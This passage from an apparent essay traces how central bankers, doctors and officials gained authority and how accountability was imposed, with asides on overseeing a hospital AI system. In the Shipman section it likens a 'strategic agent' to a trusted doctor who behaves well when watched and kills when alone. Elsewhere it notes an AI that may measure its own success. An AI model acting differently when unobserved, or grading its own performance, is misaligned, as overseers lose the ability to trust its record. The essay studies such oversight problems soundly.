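Alesina and Summers described the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation as almost perfect, though Belgium had the same inflation rate as the United States with a much less independent bank. They also found no relationship between independence and growth or unemployment, so countries with independent central banks apparently got lower inflation without losing jobs, which helps explain why the idea spread so fast. Governments carried out 266 reforms of their central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, 236 of them in developing countries, according to *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*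 (2020).

Researchers dispute whether central bank independence itself causes low inflation. Alesina and Summers pointed out that hyperinflation may have given Germans both a dislike of inflation and a preference for independent central banks, in which case the bank's independence would not fully explain the country's low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review for the US Congress, raised the same concern about the literature as a whole, which may have found only the proximate cause of low inflation. It also questioned how researchers turn legal clauses into scores, and objected to samples that mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, since a central bank that has to defend a fixed exchange rate has much less freedom to choose its inflation rate.

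In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) studied what happened after countries reformed their central banks. They sorted countries by how tightly other institutions constrained political leaders, and found that inflation fell after reform mainly where constraints were moderate. Where constraints were already strong, there was little left to fix. British inflation, for example, was low before the Bank of England became independent. Where constraints were weak, politicians could ignore the new law. In 1995, Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and the single objective of controlling inflation, but official inflation had reached 231 million percent by July 2008.

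Even in the middle group, the evidence isn't conclusive, because governments often reformed the central bank alongside other measures against inflation, and in several countries inflation began to fall some years before the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of a "seesaw effect," in which political pressure that can no longer move the central bank shifts to other policies. In Colombia, President Samper was fighting impeachment in 1995 and 1996 and could not get cheap money from the newly independent central bank. Government spending rose instead, partly through large pay increases for teachers and other public employees.

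Later work hasn't settled the matter. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found a real effect even after correcting for journals' bias towards positive results. The 2020 study of central bank reforms used newer causal methods and found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. Independence seems to help in countries where politicians would otherwise misuse their power over monetary policy but can't easily override the law. If so, insulating the agent works only when something else already restrains the principal.

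### Greenspan and the spread of deference

Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. Over that period, inflation averaged about 3% a year and the country had only two short recessions. He was especially admired for not raising rates in the mid-1990s, when unemployment was falling and many colleagues expected inflation to follow. He suspected that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, and he turned out to be right. During the 2000 presidential campaign, Senator John McCain joked that if Greenspan died, he would prop him up in dark glasses and keep him as chairman. In 2001, 74% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in Greenspan.

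Greenspan's record was in monetary policy, but people deferred to him on other subjects. Kohn thinks he was sometimes too willing to advise Congress on taxes and spending. Deference to him on financial regulation did more damage. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that oversees futures trading, asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price, such as an interest rate) needed regulation. Greenspan opposed her, along with the Treasury secretary and the head of the securities regulator. Congress blocked her agency from acting and then, in 2000, exempted most of these contracts. A 1994 law had required the Fed to prohibit unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules under it until July 2008, well after the housing market had collapsed.

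Greenspan believed that banks would police themselves because their shareholders' money was at stake. On 23 October 2008, when the government was supporting the banking system, he told a House committee that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that they hadn't. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, asked whether this meant Greenspan's view of the world had been wrong. Greenspan agreed that he had found a flaw in it, and said this had shocked him because for forty years or more he had seen "very considerable evidence that it was working exceptionally well".

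He also told the committee that banks' risk models had relied on data from the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". The bed allocator with a clean record between April and September posed the same problem. No one could tell from twenty good years what the banks would do in a bad one, and no one had a count of checked decisions on regulation comparable to the monthly inflation figure. Lange's rule against deferring to a judge outside the judge's proven area would have ruled out much of the deference Greenspan received.

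It is hard to say how much his reputation mattered. Banks lobbied hard for light regulation, the Clinton Treasury wanted it too, and Congress might have voted the same way under a less celebrated chair. The official inquiry into the crisis put great weight on his views about regulation, while other critics blame low interest rates after 2001, a charge Greenspan always disputed. He still had to testify before Congress, where a few members, including Bernie Sanders and Ron Paul, challenged him for years. The checks on him were all in place, but few of the people in charge of them saw reason to use them.

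### More power, and the inflation of 2021

The 2008 financial crisis damaged central bankers' reputations but increased their power. The Fed's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in mid-2008 to $4.5 trillion at the end of 2014, and to nearly $9 trillion in 2022, as it bought bonds to hold down long-term interest rates. Congress took back some authority with a 2010 law that barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to rescue a single firm and required the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending. The same law gave the Fed more banks to supervise.

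In a 2020 article for the IMF, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed the powers that central banks now hold. They can tax people through surprise inflation, choose which troubled firms to lend to, and steer credit towards some borrowers through the terms of their operations. As bank supervisors, they also write rules and judge who has broken them. Tucker notes that President Roosevelt was the public face of the response to the Depression, while the response in 2008 was led in public by four officials who had never held elective office.

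Tucker proposes tests for what elected politicians may properly delegate to an independent body. He asks for an objective that outsiders can monitor, and he would leave big choices about who gains and who loses to legislators. A committee with one vote per member should make the decisions, so that the chair never decides anything alone. The body should publish the principles that guide its discretion and explain itself in language the public can follow. A government that suspends the body's independence should do so formally. Any powers the body takes on in an emergency should come with a plan for ending them.

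Interest-rate policy passes most of these tests fairly well. Greenspan's influence over derivatives would have failed several, partly because there was nothing to monitor. The bond purchases are a harder case, because they raised the prices of assets that richer people mostly own, and no legislator voted on that. Tucker also warns that giving officials more responsibility can be a way of undoing their independence, because an official with enough sweeping powers will feel bound to consult politicians about how to use them.

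Inflation then came back, peaking at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 11.1% in Britain that October. The Fed had at first described the rise as temporary, and it kept its main rate near zero until March 2022. Kohn attributes part of the delay to a framework the Fed adopted in 2020, which put more weight on employment and less on acting early against inflation. Many Fed officials disagree and blame bad forecasts, pointing out that countries that hadn't changed their frameworks did about as badly. The Fed largely reversed the change in 2025.

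Public confidence in central banks fell as their performance worsened. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2023. In the Bank of England's own survey in August 2023, people dissatisfied with the Bank outnumbered satisfied ones by 21 percentage points, the worst result since the survey began in 1999. These figures also reflect party loyalty and general discontent, but they fit Kohn's view that competence is the strongest defence of independence, and that central banks have to keep earning their independence.

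### How the safeguards work

Losing public confidence doesn't by itself make a central bank answer to anyone. Accountability requires formal arrangements, and Britain's are the most explicit. Parliament gave the Bank of England the objective of price stability, and each year the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) defines that as a target inflation rate, currently 2%. The Bank chooses the interest rate, while elected politicians choose the goal, an arrangement economists call instrument independence. A separate agency, the Office for National Statistics, calculates inflation, so the Bank doesn't measure its own success, whereas the hospital's AI system may have done so.

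If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, the governor must write the Chancellor an open letter explaining what went wrong, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that will take. The governor must write again if inflation is still out of range three months later. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%. The letter carries no penalty, and even when inflation was nine points above target in 2022, the rule only required more letters. The rule is still useful after a long run of success, when nobody in government feels like asking for an explanation, because it requires one whenever inflation crosses a fixed threshold.

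New Zealand had a tougher-looking sanction, the threat of dismissing the governor, but didn't use it when inflation went slightly above the agreed range in the mid-1990s. Such a severe sanction is hard to use for a small miss, and perhaps it shouldn't be used, since events outside a central bank's control can easily push inflation off target for a year.

Publishing votes makes committee members individually answerable for decisions they could otherwise attribute to the group. The nine members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee each have one vote, and the Bank publishes who voted for what. The other members outvoted King, the governor, in 2005 and again in 2007. But when votes are published, angry politicians can also see whom to blame. The European Central Bank keeps individual votes secret, partly to protect its members from pressure in their home countries.

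At hearings, legislators can ask questions that the bank didn't choose. The Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year. In July 2026, a Democrat on a House committee asked the new chair, Kevin Warsh, whether he worked for Donald Trump. "Our independence came from you," he replied, according to IANS's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026). He was right about the law, since Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate at any time. How much a hearing achieves depends on the questioners, and Greenspan's were often deferential.

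Fixed terms both protect central bankers and limit them. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years. The president nominates replacements, and the Senate must confirm them. A president who dislikes the Fed's policy can therefore change it gradually as seats open, and faster if governors leave early.

Several countries also let the government overrule the bank if it does so publicly. In Britain, the Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. It must put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and it can last no longer than three months. New Zealand's 1989 law allowed a similar order for up to a year. Canada's version dates from a dispute in 1961, when the government tried to force out the central bank's governor, James Coyne. His successor, Louis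 Rasminsky, wanted ministers to be able to issue written, public instructions so that they could no longer pressure the bank in private and then deny responsibility. No British or Canadian government has used these powers. Because the powers exist, a government that lets the bank's decision stand has chosen to do so. They also meet Tucker's demand that any suspension be formal.

Outsiders also review the work itself. After the inflation of 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Fed, to examine its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much worse, though other forecasters had done about as badly, and that some of its key software was seriously out of date. He made twelve recommendations, including that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop the fan charts it had used for decades to show uncertainty. The review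 had limits. The Bank commissioned it, a fellow central banker wrote it, and it did not cover whether the interest-rate decisions had been right. But Bernanke could read the models and talk to the people who ran them, which a parliamentary committee would struggle to do.

### When politicians want the power back

Elected governments' power to take authority back is a safeguard only if they use it for the public's benefit. Tucker describes Burns, the standard cautionary example, as a leading economist who put Nixon's re-election ahead of the Fed's legal duties. Inflation passed 12% in 1974, although an oil crisis and the end of price controls contributed. Turkey is a more recent and starker case. President Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, removed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19% to 8.5% by early 2023.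 Official inflation reached 85% in October 2022.

Kohn argued in his lecture that threats to the Fed's independence have risen to levels not seen since 1951. President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates, and in August 2025 he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, whose term runs to 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor before. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies, and nobody has charged her with a crime. In 2026 the Justice Department also tried to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case.

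Under the Federal Reserve Act, a president may remove a governor only "for cause". The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause and that no court may review the decision. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. It held that courts can review a removal, that a governor must first get notice of the charges and a chance to respond, and that a judge can keep the governor in office while the case continues. The majority also wanted a "substantial threshold" for cause, which would depend on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to the job. It reasoned that without such a threshold, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind. The Court didn't decide whether the allegations against Governor Cook would meet the threshold.

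The dissenting justices had reasonable points. Accountability would be weak if nobody could remove a governor for fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Thomas thought "for cause" required only a cause, and Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court decided the same day. *Slaughter* ended the same kind of protection for the heads of most other independent agencies. It also overturned a precedent that had stood for 91 years, Sherman reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

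The Court made an exception for the Fed because of its history, going back to the national bank that Congress chartered in 1791. A product-safety regulator with an excellent record lost its legal protection, while the Fed kept its own four years after the worst inflation in four decades. An agency's record may help it win political support, but the Court didn't compare the agencies' records when it decided which to protect.

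The pressure hasn't visibly changed interest rates so far. In June 2026 the Fed's committee, including Warsh, Trump's choice as chair, voted 12 to 0 against the cut Trump wanted, as Kuttner noted in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady* (2026).

The dispute over Cook's removal is still open. The Supreme Court had indicated in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to answer, and in October the White House set up a committee of inquiry made up of Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer called the committee "a façade" for a decision already made and said Cook would not appear. The hearing is due on 14 December 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’*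 (2026), and both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit in the meantime. If the committee recommends removal and Trump acts on it, the courts will have to decide what "cause" means. If they set a low bar, a president who wants different interest rates could search each governor's past for grounds for removal.

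## How doctors gained authority and were made to answer for it

Anyone can compare the Bank of England's record with a published target, using figures from a separate agency, but for most of the twentieth century nobody could check a surgeon or a family doctor this way. Hospitals seldom published their results, and patients who got better couldn't know how they would have done with another doctor. Governments in Britain, the United States and many other countries relied largely on self-regulation, in which doctors decided who could join the profession, what counted as good work and whom to punish.

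### Control came before most of the cures

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson gave an influential account of this arrangement in 1970. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) divides his account into two stages. First, an occupation shows that it does reliable and valuable work, usually with the help of training requirements, a code of ethics and a professional association. Then the state grants it autonomy, which no occupation can take for itself. In Freidson's account, this grant depends on the public believing that members put their clients first, whether or not they do.

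After that, nobody outside the profession has the power to regulate it, so if it is lenient with its members, they can practise as they please. Freidson thought this had left doctors with "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability" of their knowledge. He blamed the autonomy rather than the kind of people who become doctors. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (Light and Levine, 1988) adds that individual doctors also claimed autonomy, and used it to frustrate the profession's own attempts to monitor them. In practice, each doctor was left to do much of the checking that the state had left to the profession.

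The dates in Paul Starr's history, *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), only partly fit Freidson's first stage, which suggests that doctors earned their authority with results. American states abolished their licensing laws in the 1830s and 1840s, according to Weisz's *Medical Authority* (2019). Starr writes, in a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist (2010), that early studies of medical treatment were finding that accepted techniques had no value, and that doctors had nothing better to offer.

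Licensing returned late in the century. West Virginia passed the first effective law, which set educational standards and made it a crime to practise without a licence. Doctors who objected took the case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1889, according to the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. In 1908 the American Medical Association (AMA), which wanted to close weak medical schools, asked the Carnegie Foundation to inspect them all. The foundation sent Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, and published his scathing report in 1910. Within four years, 31 states were refusing licences to new graduates of the lowest-rated schools, according to Barry's *The Great Influenza*. The number of schools fell from about 160 in 1906 to 81 in 1922.

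Doctors also got rid of the customers best placed to check on them. Around 1900, employers, fraternal lodges and government departments invited doctors to bid for contracts to treat whole groups of people. Light and Levine cite estimates that a quarter to a third of the population in various cities got care this way. Medical societies threatened to expel members who bid, and hospitals could shut out a doctor who wasn't in good standing with the local society. A railway buying care for thousands of workers might have noticed if one doctor's patients died more often than another's, but a single patient had little chance of noticing.

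By the 1920s the medical profession had secured control of its training, fees and hospitals. Antibiotics and other advances followed over the next few decades, according to an extract from Starr in The Incidental Economist's *A system at war with itself*. These advances confirmed a confidence in doctors that was already built into the law.

Starr's critics think he makes this look too much like a power grab. A review in The New York Review of Books says he understates how much scientific progress helped doctors win public trust, and that the AMA's campaign against patent medicines protected people from worthless and dangerous products as well as protecting doctors' incomes. Doctors in 1920 had some treatments that worked, including an antitoxin for diphtheria, and surgery was much safer than it had been two generations earlier.

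Closing the weak schools also seems to have saved lives. Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, found that closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%. Infant mortality then fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, which suggests that some of the missing doctors had been doing harm. (The closures had other costs. Five of the seven medical schools for Black students shut, at a time when most of the others wouldn't admit them.)

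So the public did benefit from the authority it gave doctors. But much of the early benefit came from keeping bad doctors out, which didn't show that the good ones' treatments worked. Weisz observes that for a long time doctors' credentials served to guarantee a minimal level of good practice, while authority over what doctors actually did remained "very fuzzy". A hospital that approves an AI system once and then accepts whatever it recommends is similarly relying on the initial approval instead of checking the recommendations.

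### An operation that nobody tested

William Halsted, the first chief of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, developed the radical mastectomy in the 1880s and 1890s to treat breast cancer. The surgeon removed the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. Many women were left with a sunken chest and a permanently swollen arm. Halsted believed that the cancer spread from the breast to the nodes and only later to the rest of the body, and that a wide enough operation could therefore remove all of it.

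Halsted's results were good for the time. By 1907 he could report that at least 40% of his patients were alive after three years, more than among women who had no surgery, according to *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence*. But surgeons chose whom to operate on, and women with small tumours tend to live longer regardless of treatment. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment versus Authority*, wrote that for most treatments only random assignment can separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of choosing the patients. Halsted also put great weight on how rarely the cancer came back in the chest, but a wider operation can reduce such recurrences without helping patients live longer.

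Halsted's pupils went on to run surgery departments across the country and taught the operation to their own pupils. George Crile, a surgeon in Cleveland, argued for removing only the breast, but he didn't persuade most of his colleagues. The oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee has estimated that about half a million women had the radical operation.

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, suspected that breast cancer had often spread through the body before anyone found it, in which case removing more tissue came too late. In 1967 he became chairman of the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project. According to *The History of Early Breast Cancer Treatment*, the project had started ten years earlier to test treatments used alongside cancer surgery. Its trial B-04 began in 1971.

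The trial had two parts. In the first, 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed free of cancer were randomly assigned to one of three treatments: the radical operation, removal of only the breast followed by radiation, or removal of only the breast, with the nodes taken out later if cancer appeared in them. In the second, 586 women whose nodes seemed to be affected had either the radical operation or removal of the breast followed by radiation. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (Fisher and colleagues, 2002) gives these death rates, where 1 means the same rate as after the radical operation.

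| Nodes at the start | Treatment | Relative death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed clear | Breast removed, then radiation | 1.08 | 0.91–1.28 |
| Seemed clear | Breast removed, nodes only if needed | 1.03 | 0.87–1.23 |
| Seemed affected | Breast removed, then radiation | 1.06 | 0.89–1.27 |

All three intervals include 1, so the trial found no significant advantage for the bigger operation, though Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that it couldn't rule out differences of a few percentage points.

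The nodes provided the most direct test of Halsted's theory. If cancer had to pass through them to reach the rest of the body, leaving cancerous nodes in place should have led to more deaths. According to *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer*, around 40% of the women who underwent the radical operation had cancer in their nodes. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about the same proportion of the third group must have had it too, but their surgeons left it there. Fewer than half of those women later developed visible disease in the armpit, and the third group as a whole lived about as long as the others.

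The long follow-up also mattered, because many people in 1971 thought that a woman who had gone five years without disease was probably cured. AuntMinnie's *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery* quotes Fisher and colleagues as finding that a substantial proportion of events, such as recurrences and deaths, came after five years. Only 19% of the women with apparently clear nodes who had the radical operation were alive and free of disease at 25 years. A surgeon's five-year record might have looked excellent only because it left out later recurrences and deaths.

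Early results were enough to change practice. In 1979 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health stopped recommending the radical operation as the standard treatment. Another of Fisher's trials later supported removing only the tumour and giving radiation.

Halsted may well have been the best surgeon in America, but his skill had no bearing on what B-04 measured, and neither did Fisher's standing. In 1994 the public learned that a surgeon in Montreal had falsified records of patients in the group's later trials. Fisher lost the chairmanship, and the argument over how he had handled the fraud lasted several years. A re-analysis of the tumour-removal trial without that surgeon's patients gave the same result. A hospital could test a bed allocator with a randomised comparison like B-04, by returning the job to the nurses in randomly chosen weeks, which would also keep them in practice.

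### Research that doctors approved of

For decades, people in medical trials had little protection beyond the judgement of the researchers. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 400 Black men with untreated syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and about 200 men without the disease for comparison. Staff told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood". Penicillin was a standard cure for syphilis by the late 1940s, but the researchers worked to keep the men from getting it. Estimates of how many died of the disease range from 28 to more than 100.

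The researchers hardly hid this from other doctors. They published about a dozen papers on the study, starting in 1936. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Service in San Francisco, complained about the study in 1966 and 1968. In 1969 the government convened a panel, almost all of them doctors, who had the knowledge and power to stop the study but decided it should go on. Buxtun eventually took the story to a journalist, the Associated Press published it in July 1972, and the study was over by the end of that year.

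Tuskegee was unusually long and cruel, but there were other cases. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, described 22 studies in which researchers had risked their subjects' health or lives, apparently without telling most of them. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children at a home for the mentally disabled. Others withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections, some of whom developed rheumatic fever. Beecher took his examples mostly from published work at respected institutions. He had started with 50 studies, only two of which mentioned consent.

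Beecher did not want much regulation, however. He thought consent was important but hard to obtain fully, and that an informed, conscientious and compassionate researcher was a more reliable safeguard. This conclusion is odd given his own evidence, since most of the researchers he described had that reputation.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. His patients liked him, and many valued his home visits. He also murdered a large number of his patients, often during those visits and usually by injecting them with diamorphine (medical heroin). A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith then examined 888 cases and found that he had killed another 200 patients (Shipman Inquiry, *Sixth Report*, 2005). It found compelling evidence in 394 of the cases that he was not responsible.

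There were early warnings about Shipman. In 1976 a court fined him for forging prescriptions for pethidine, a painkiller he was addicted to. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. He later collected large amounts of diamorphine by prescribing it for patients who didn't need it or had already died.

Shipman could also certify most of the deaths himself. *The Shipman Inquiry* (Smith, 2003) called for radical change in a system that largely took the word of a single doctor. Cremation required a second doctor's signature, but the second doctor usually relied on what Shipman said. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice that countersigned his forms, told the coroner that his patients seemed to be dying at roughly three times the rate of her own. Local undertakers had noticed that many of the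 dead were elderly women found fully dressed in their chairs. The police investigated for a few weeks, did not check whether Shipman had a criminal record, and closed the case. He killed three more women before one victim's daughter, a solicitor, saw a badly typed will that left everything to him.

Monitoring routine figures could also have raised the alarm about Shipman. A statistical analysis in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into deaths at an English hospital, tracked deaths among the elderly patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. It charted deaths above the expected rate for each doctor and set a threshold for an alarm. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed it. Eleven of the twelve worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, so most of the alarms probably had an innocent cause. Somebody would still have had to investigate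 all twelve doctors, including Shipman, whose patients adored him. That was a small number to investigate, but nobody had the job of checking the figures.

Smith's fifth report found that local health bodies had lacked monitoring systems that might have caught Shipman. According to The Health Foundation, it also linked the long silence about him to a general reverence for doctors. The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quotes Smith's remark that the GMC had "focused too much on being fair to doctors".

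Of the cases so far, Shipman most resembles the strategic agent in the formal models. Thousands of people could truthfully have said he was a good doctor to them. Their experience was no evidence about what he did when he was alone with a patient he meant to kill, and it made everyone slower to suspect him.

### Proof that drugs work

Nearly every safeguard that now limits doctors' authority was a response to a particular disaster. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed a sedative called thalidomide to pregnant women, and perhaps 10,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs. The United States avoided most of this harm because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company applying to sell the drug for better evidence of safety and refused to approve it.

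Congress responded in October 1962 with a law that required companies to show, with "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA could already act against unsafe drugs like thalidomide under a 1938 law, passed after a medicine killed more than a hundred people. The demand for proof of effectiveness came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating drug prices and whose bill had stalled until photographs of babies harmed by thalidomide appeared.

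Under the law, the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. Some manufacturers offered testimonials from experienced doctors instead of trials. In 1973 the Supreme Court accepted that doctors' impressions, however strongly held, couldn't replace controlled studies.

The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had dropped by more than half after the law, and argued that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained. Other researchers pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. The law's effect on innovation is still disputed, but the thousand ineffective products are hard to dismiss. The law didn't cover operations, which is one reason the radical mastectomy wasn't rigorously tested until Fisher's work.

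### Consent and ethics boards

The rules on consent changed through lawsuits by individual patients. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk at the FBI, had an operation on his back and was partly paralysed afterwards. The surgeon hadn't told him about the risk of paralysis, which he put at about 1%. Until his case, American courts had mostly asked whether a doctor had told the patient what other doctors usually would. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington asked instead what a reasonable patient would want to know. Many states followed, though about half still use the older test.

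Britain followed 43 years later, in 2015, when the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. The case concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, who had about a 9% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't usually discuss this risk, partly because she thought it would lead most such women to ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician's explanation was the best argument against her, because it meant she expected her patients to choose differently if they knew.

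These rulings gave patients a right to information, but patients don't always understand what they are told. In a 2010 study in Massachusetts, almost nine in ten patients who had agreed to a procedure to widen a narrowed heart artery believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack. Their cardiologists mostly thought it would only relieve chest pain. A 2017 review of 105 trials found that leaflets and videos designed to help patients decide left them better informed and with a more accurate idea of the risks.

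Congress held hearings on human experiments after the Tuskegee story, and in 1974 it passed a law that made research institutions set up ethics boards to approve studies in advance. In 1966 the Public Health Service had already required similar reviews at the institutions it funded, while its own study in Alabama continued. Under the later federal rules, a board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution, and nobody like that seems to have had a say over the Alabama study in 1969.

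It is hard to say how well the boards work. Abusive studies on the scale of Tuskegee have become rare in the United States, but journals, courts and public attitudes also changed over the same period. A 2011 review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies showed a lot of inconsistency between boards, but contained hardly any evidence on whether the boards protect people.

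The drawbacks of ethics review are easier to see. One study of medical records and surveys needed approval at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and getting it took about 4,700 hours of staff time over 19 months. One board exempted the study from review, while another rejected it as too risky. In 2007 federal regulators halted the collection of data on a checklist that had greatly reduced bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units, because the researchers hadn't obtained full ethics approval. The regulators relented a few months later. People blame a board for approving a dangerous study but hardly ever for delaying a useful one.

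### Publishing results and rechecking doctors

Surgical results became public in Britain after a scandal at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Babies who had heart surgery there were dying at an unusually high rate, and Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, began raising concerns in 1990 and collecting figures to support them. Senior colleagues resisted him, and he eventually left for a job in Australia. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. It recommended that patients be able to see how hospitals and their units perform. At about the same time, ministers were preparing to give the best-rated hospitals more autonomy. Heart surgeons started to publish results by name a few years later, and surgeons in several other specialties followed in 2013.

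New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990. The state's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. Rates also fell elsewhere, however, and a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues found that publication had led surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania to choose healthier patients, with worse outcomes for the sickest. In north-west England, an analysis of more than 25,000 bypass patients found that deaths fell after publication, with no sign that surgeons were turning away risky cases. Whether publication helps probably depends on how well the figures adjust for risk and on whether surgeons trust the adjustment.

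Bristol also strengthened the case for rechecking doctors during their careers. Weisz notes that in the 1960s a doctor's training and certification were supposed to last a whole career. This assumes that skills don't fade, which recent work on doctors who use AI gives one reason to doubt. The GMC planned to start periodic checks, called revalidation, in 2005. Smith's fifth report criticised the plan so strongly that the government ordered a review, though the GMC argued in *Building on the GMC's achievements* that it could play an important part in an effective system. Revalidation began in December 2012. Every five years, a senior doctor now uses annual appraisals and feedback from colleagues and patients to recommend whether each doctor should keep a licence.

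The evidence that regularly rechecking doctors makes patients safer is weak. In Britain it has made annual appraisals normal, but most evaluations there rely on doctors' own reports, and many doctors report little change in how they practise. The United States offers a better comparison, because specialists in internal medicine who qualified before 1990 got certificates for life, while later ones have to recertify every ten years. Two studies in 2014 compared the groups. One found no difference in avoidable hospital admissions, and the other found none on ten measures of the quality of care.

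Revalidation might catch a doctor who has fallen badly behind, but would have been a poor way to catch Shipman. The appraiser works mainly from material that the doctor supplies, and Shipman's patients would have given him excellent feedback. Unlike B-04, revalidation also assesses a doctor's general standing and has no comparison group. Counting his patients' deaths or checking his stocks of diamorphine would have been cruder but much more useful.

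### Reform after scandal

Doctors became answerable partly because of scandals and partly because of the cost of care. Light and Levine describe how the bills from a doctor-run system led insurers, employers and government programmes to compare doctors' practices and question their decisions. In effect, the cost of care brought back the large buyers that the profession had driven off before the 1920s.

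Still, in the thalidomide, Tuskegee and Bristol cases, somebody had already proposed the remedy or was already collecting the figures, but this led to no change until the public was horrified. Even public horror isn't always enough. Smith recommended in 2003 that someone independent should examine the cause of every death, but England and Wales didn't make this a legal requirement until September 2024.

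The radical mastectomy never produced a scandal of that kind. Women who survived were grateful to their surgeons, deaths were blamed on the cancer, and no patient could have known that a smaller operation would have worked as well. If an AI system did slightly worse than people would have done across many thousands of cases, the harm could go unnoticed for the same reason, so waiting for a public outcry would be a weak safeguard.

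## Officials whose achievements put them beyond control

Most public officials lack the legal right to govern themselves that doctors had. A president or mayor can overrule them, and a legislature can cut their budget. Yet some American officials became so successful that the politicians above them stopped trying to control them.

### Why politicians give way to an agency

In 1905 Congress gave control of the national forest reserves to Gifford Pinchot, who ran the forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture. The reserves had belonged to the Department of the Interior, and Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had fought the transfer. Two years earlier Cannon had called Pinchot's bureau a cheat and a fraud. Pinchot publicised the bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else knew as much about forests. He also recruited supporters who had little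 else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Once he had the forests, he charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the new law did not mention.

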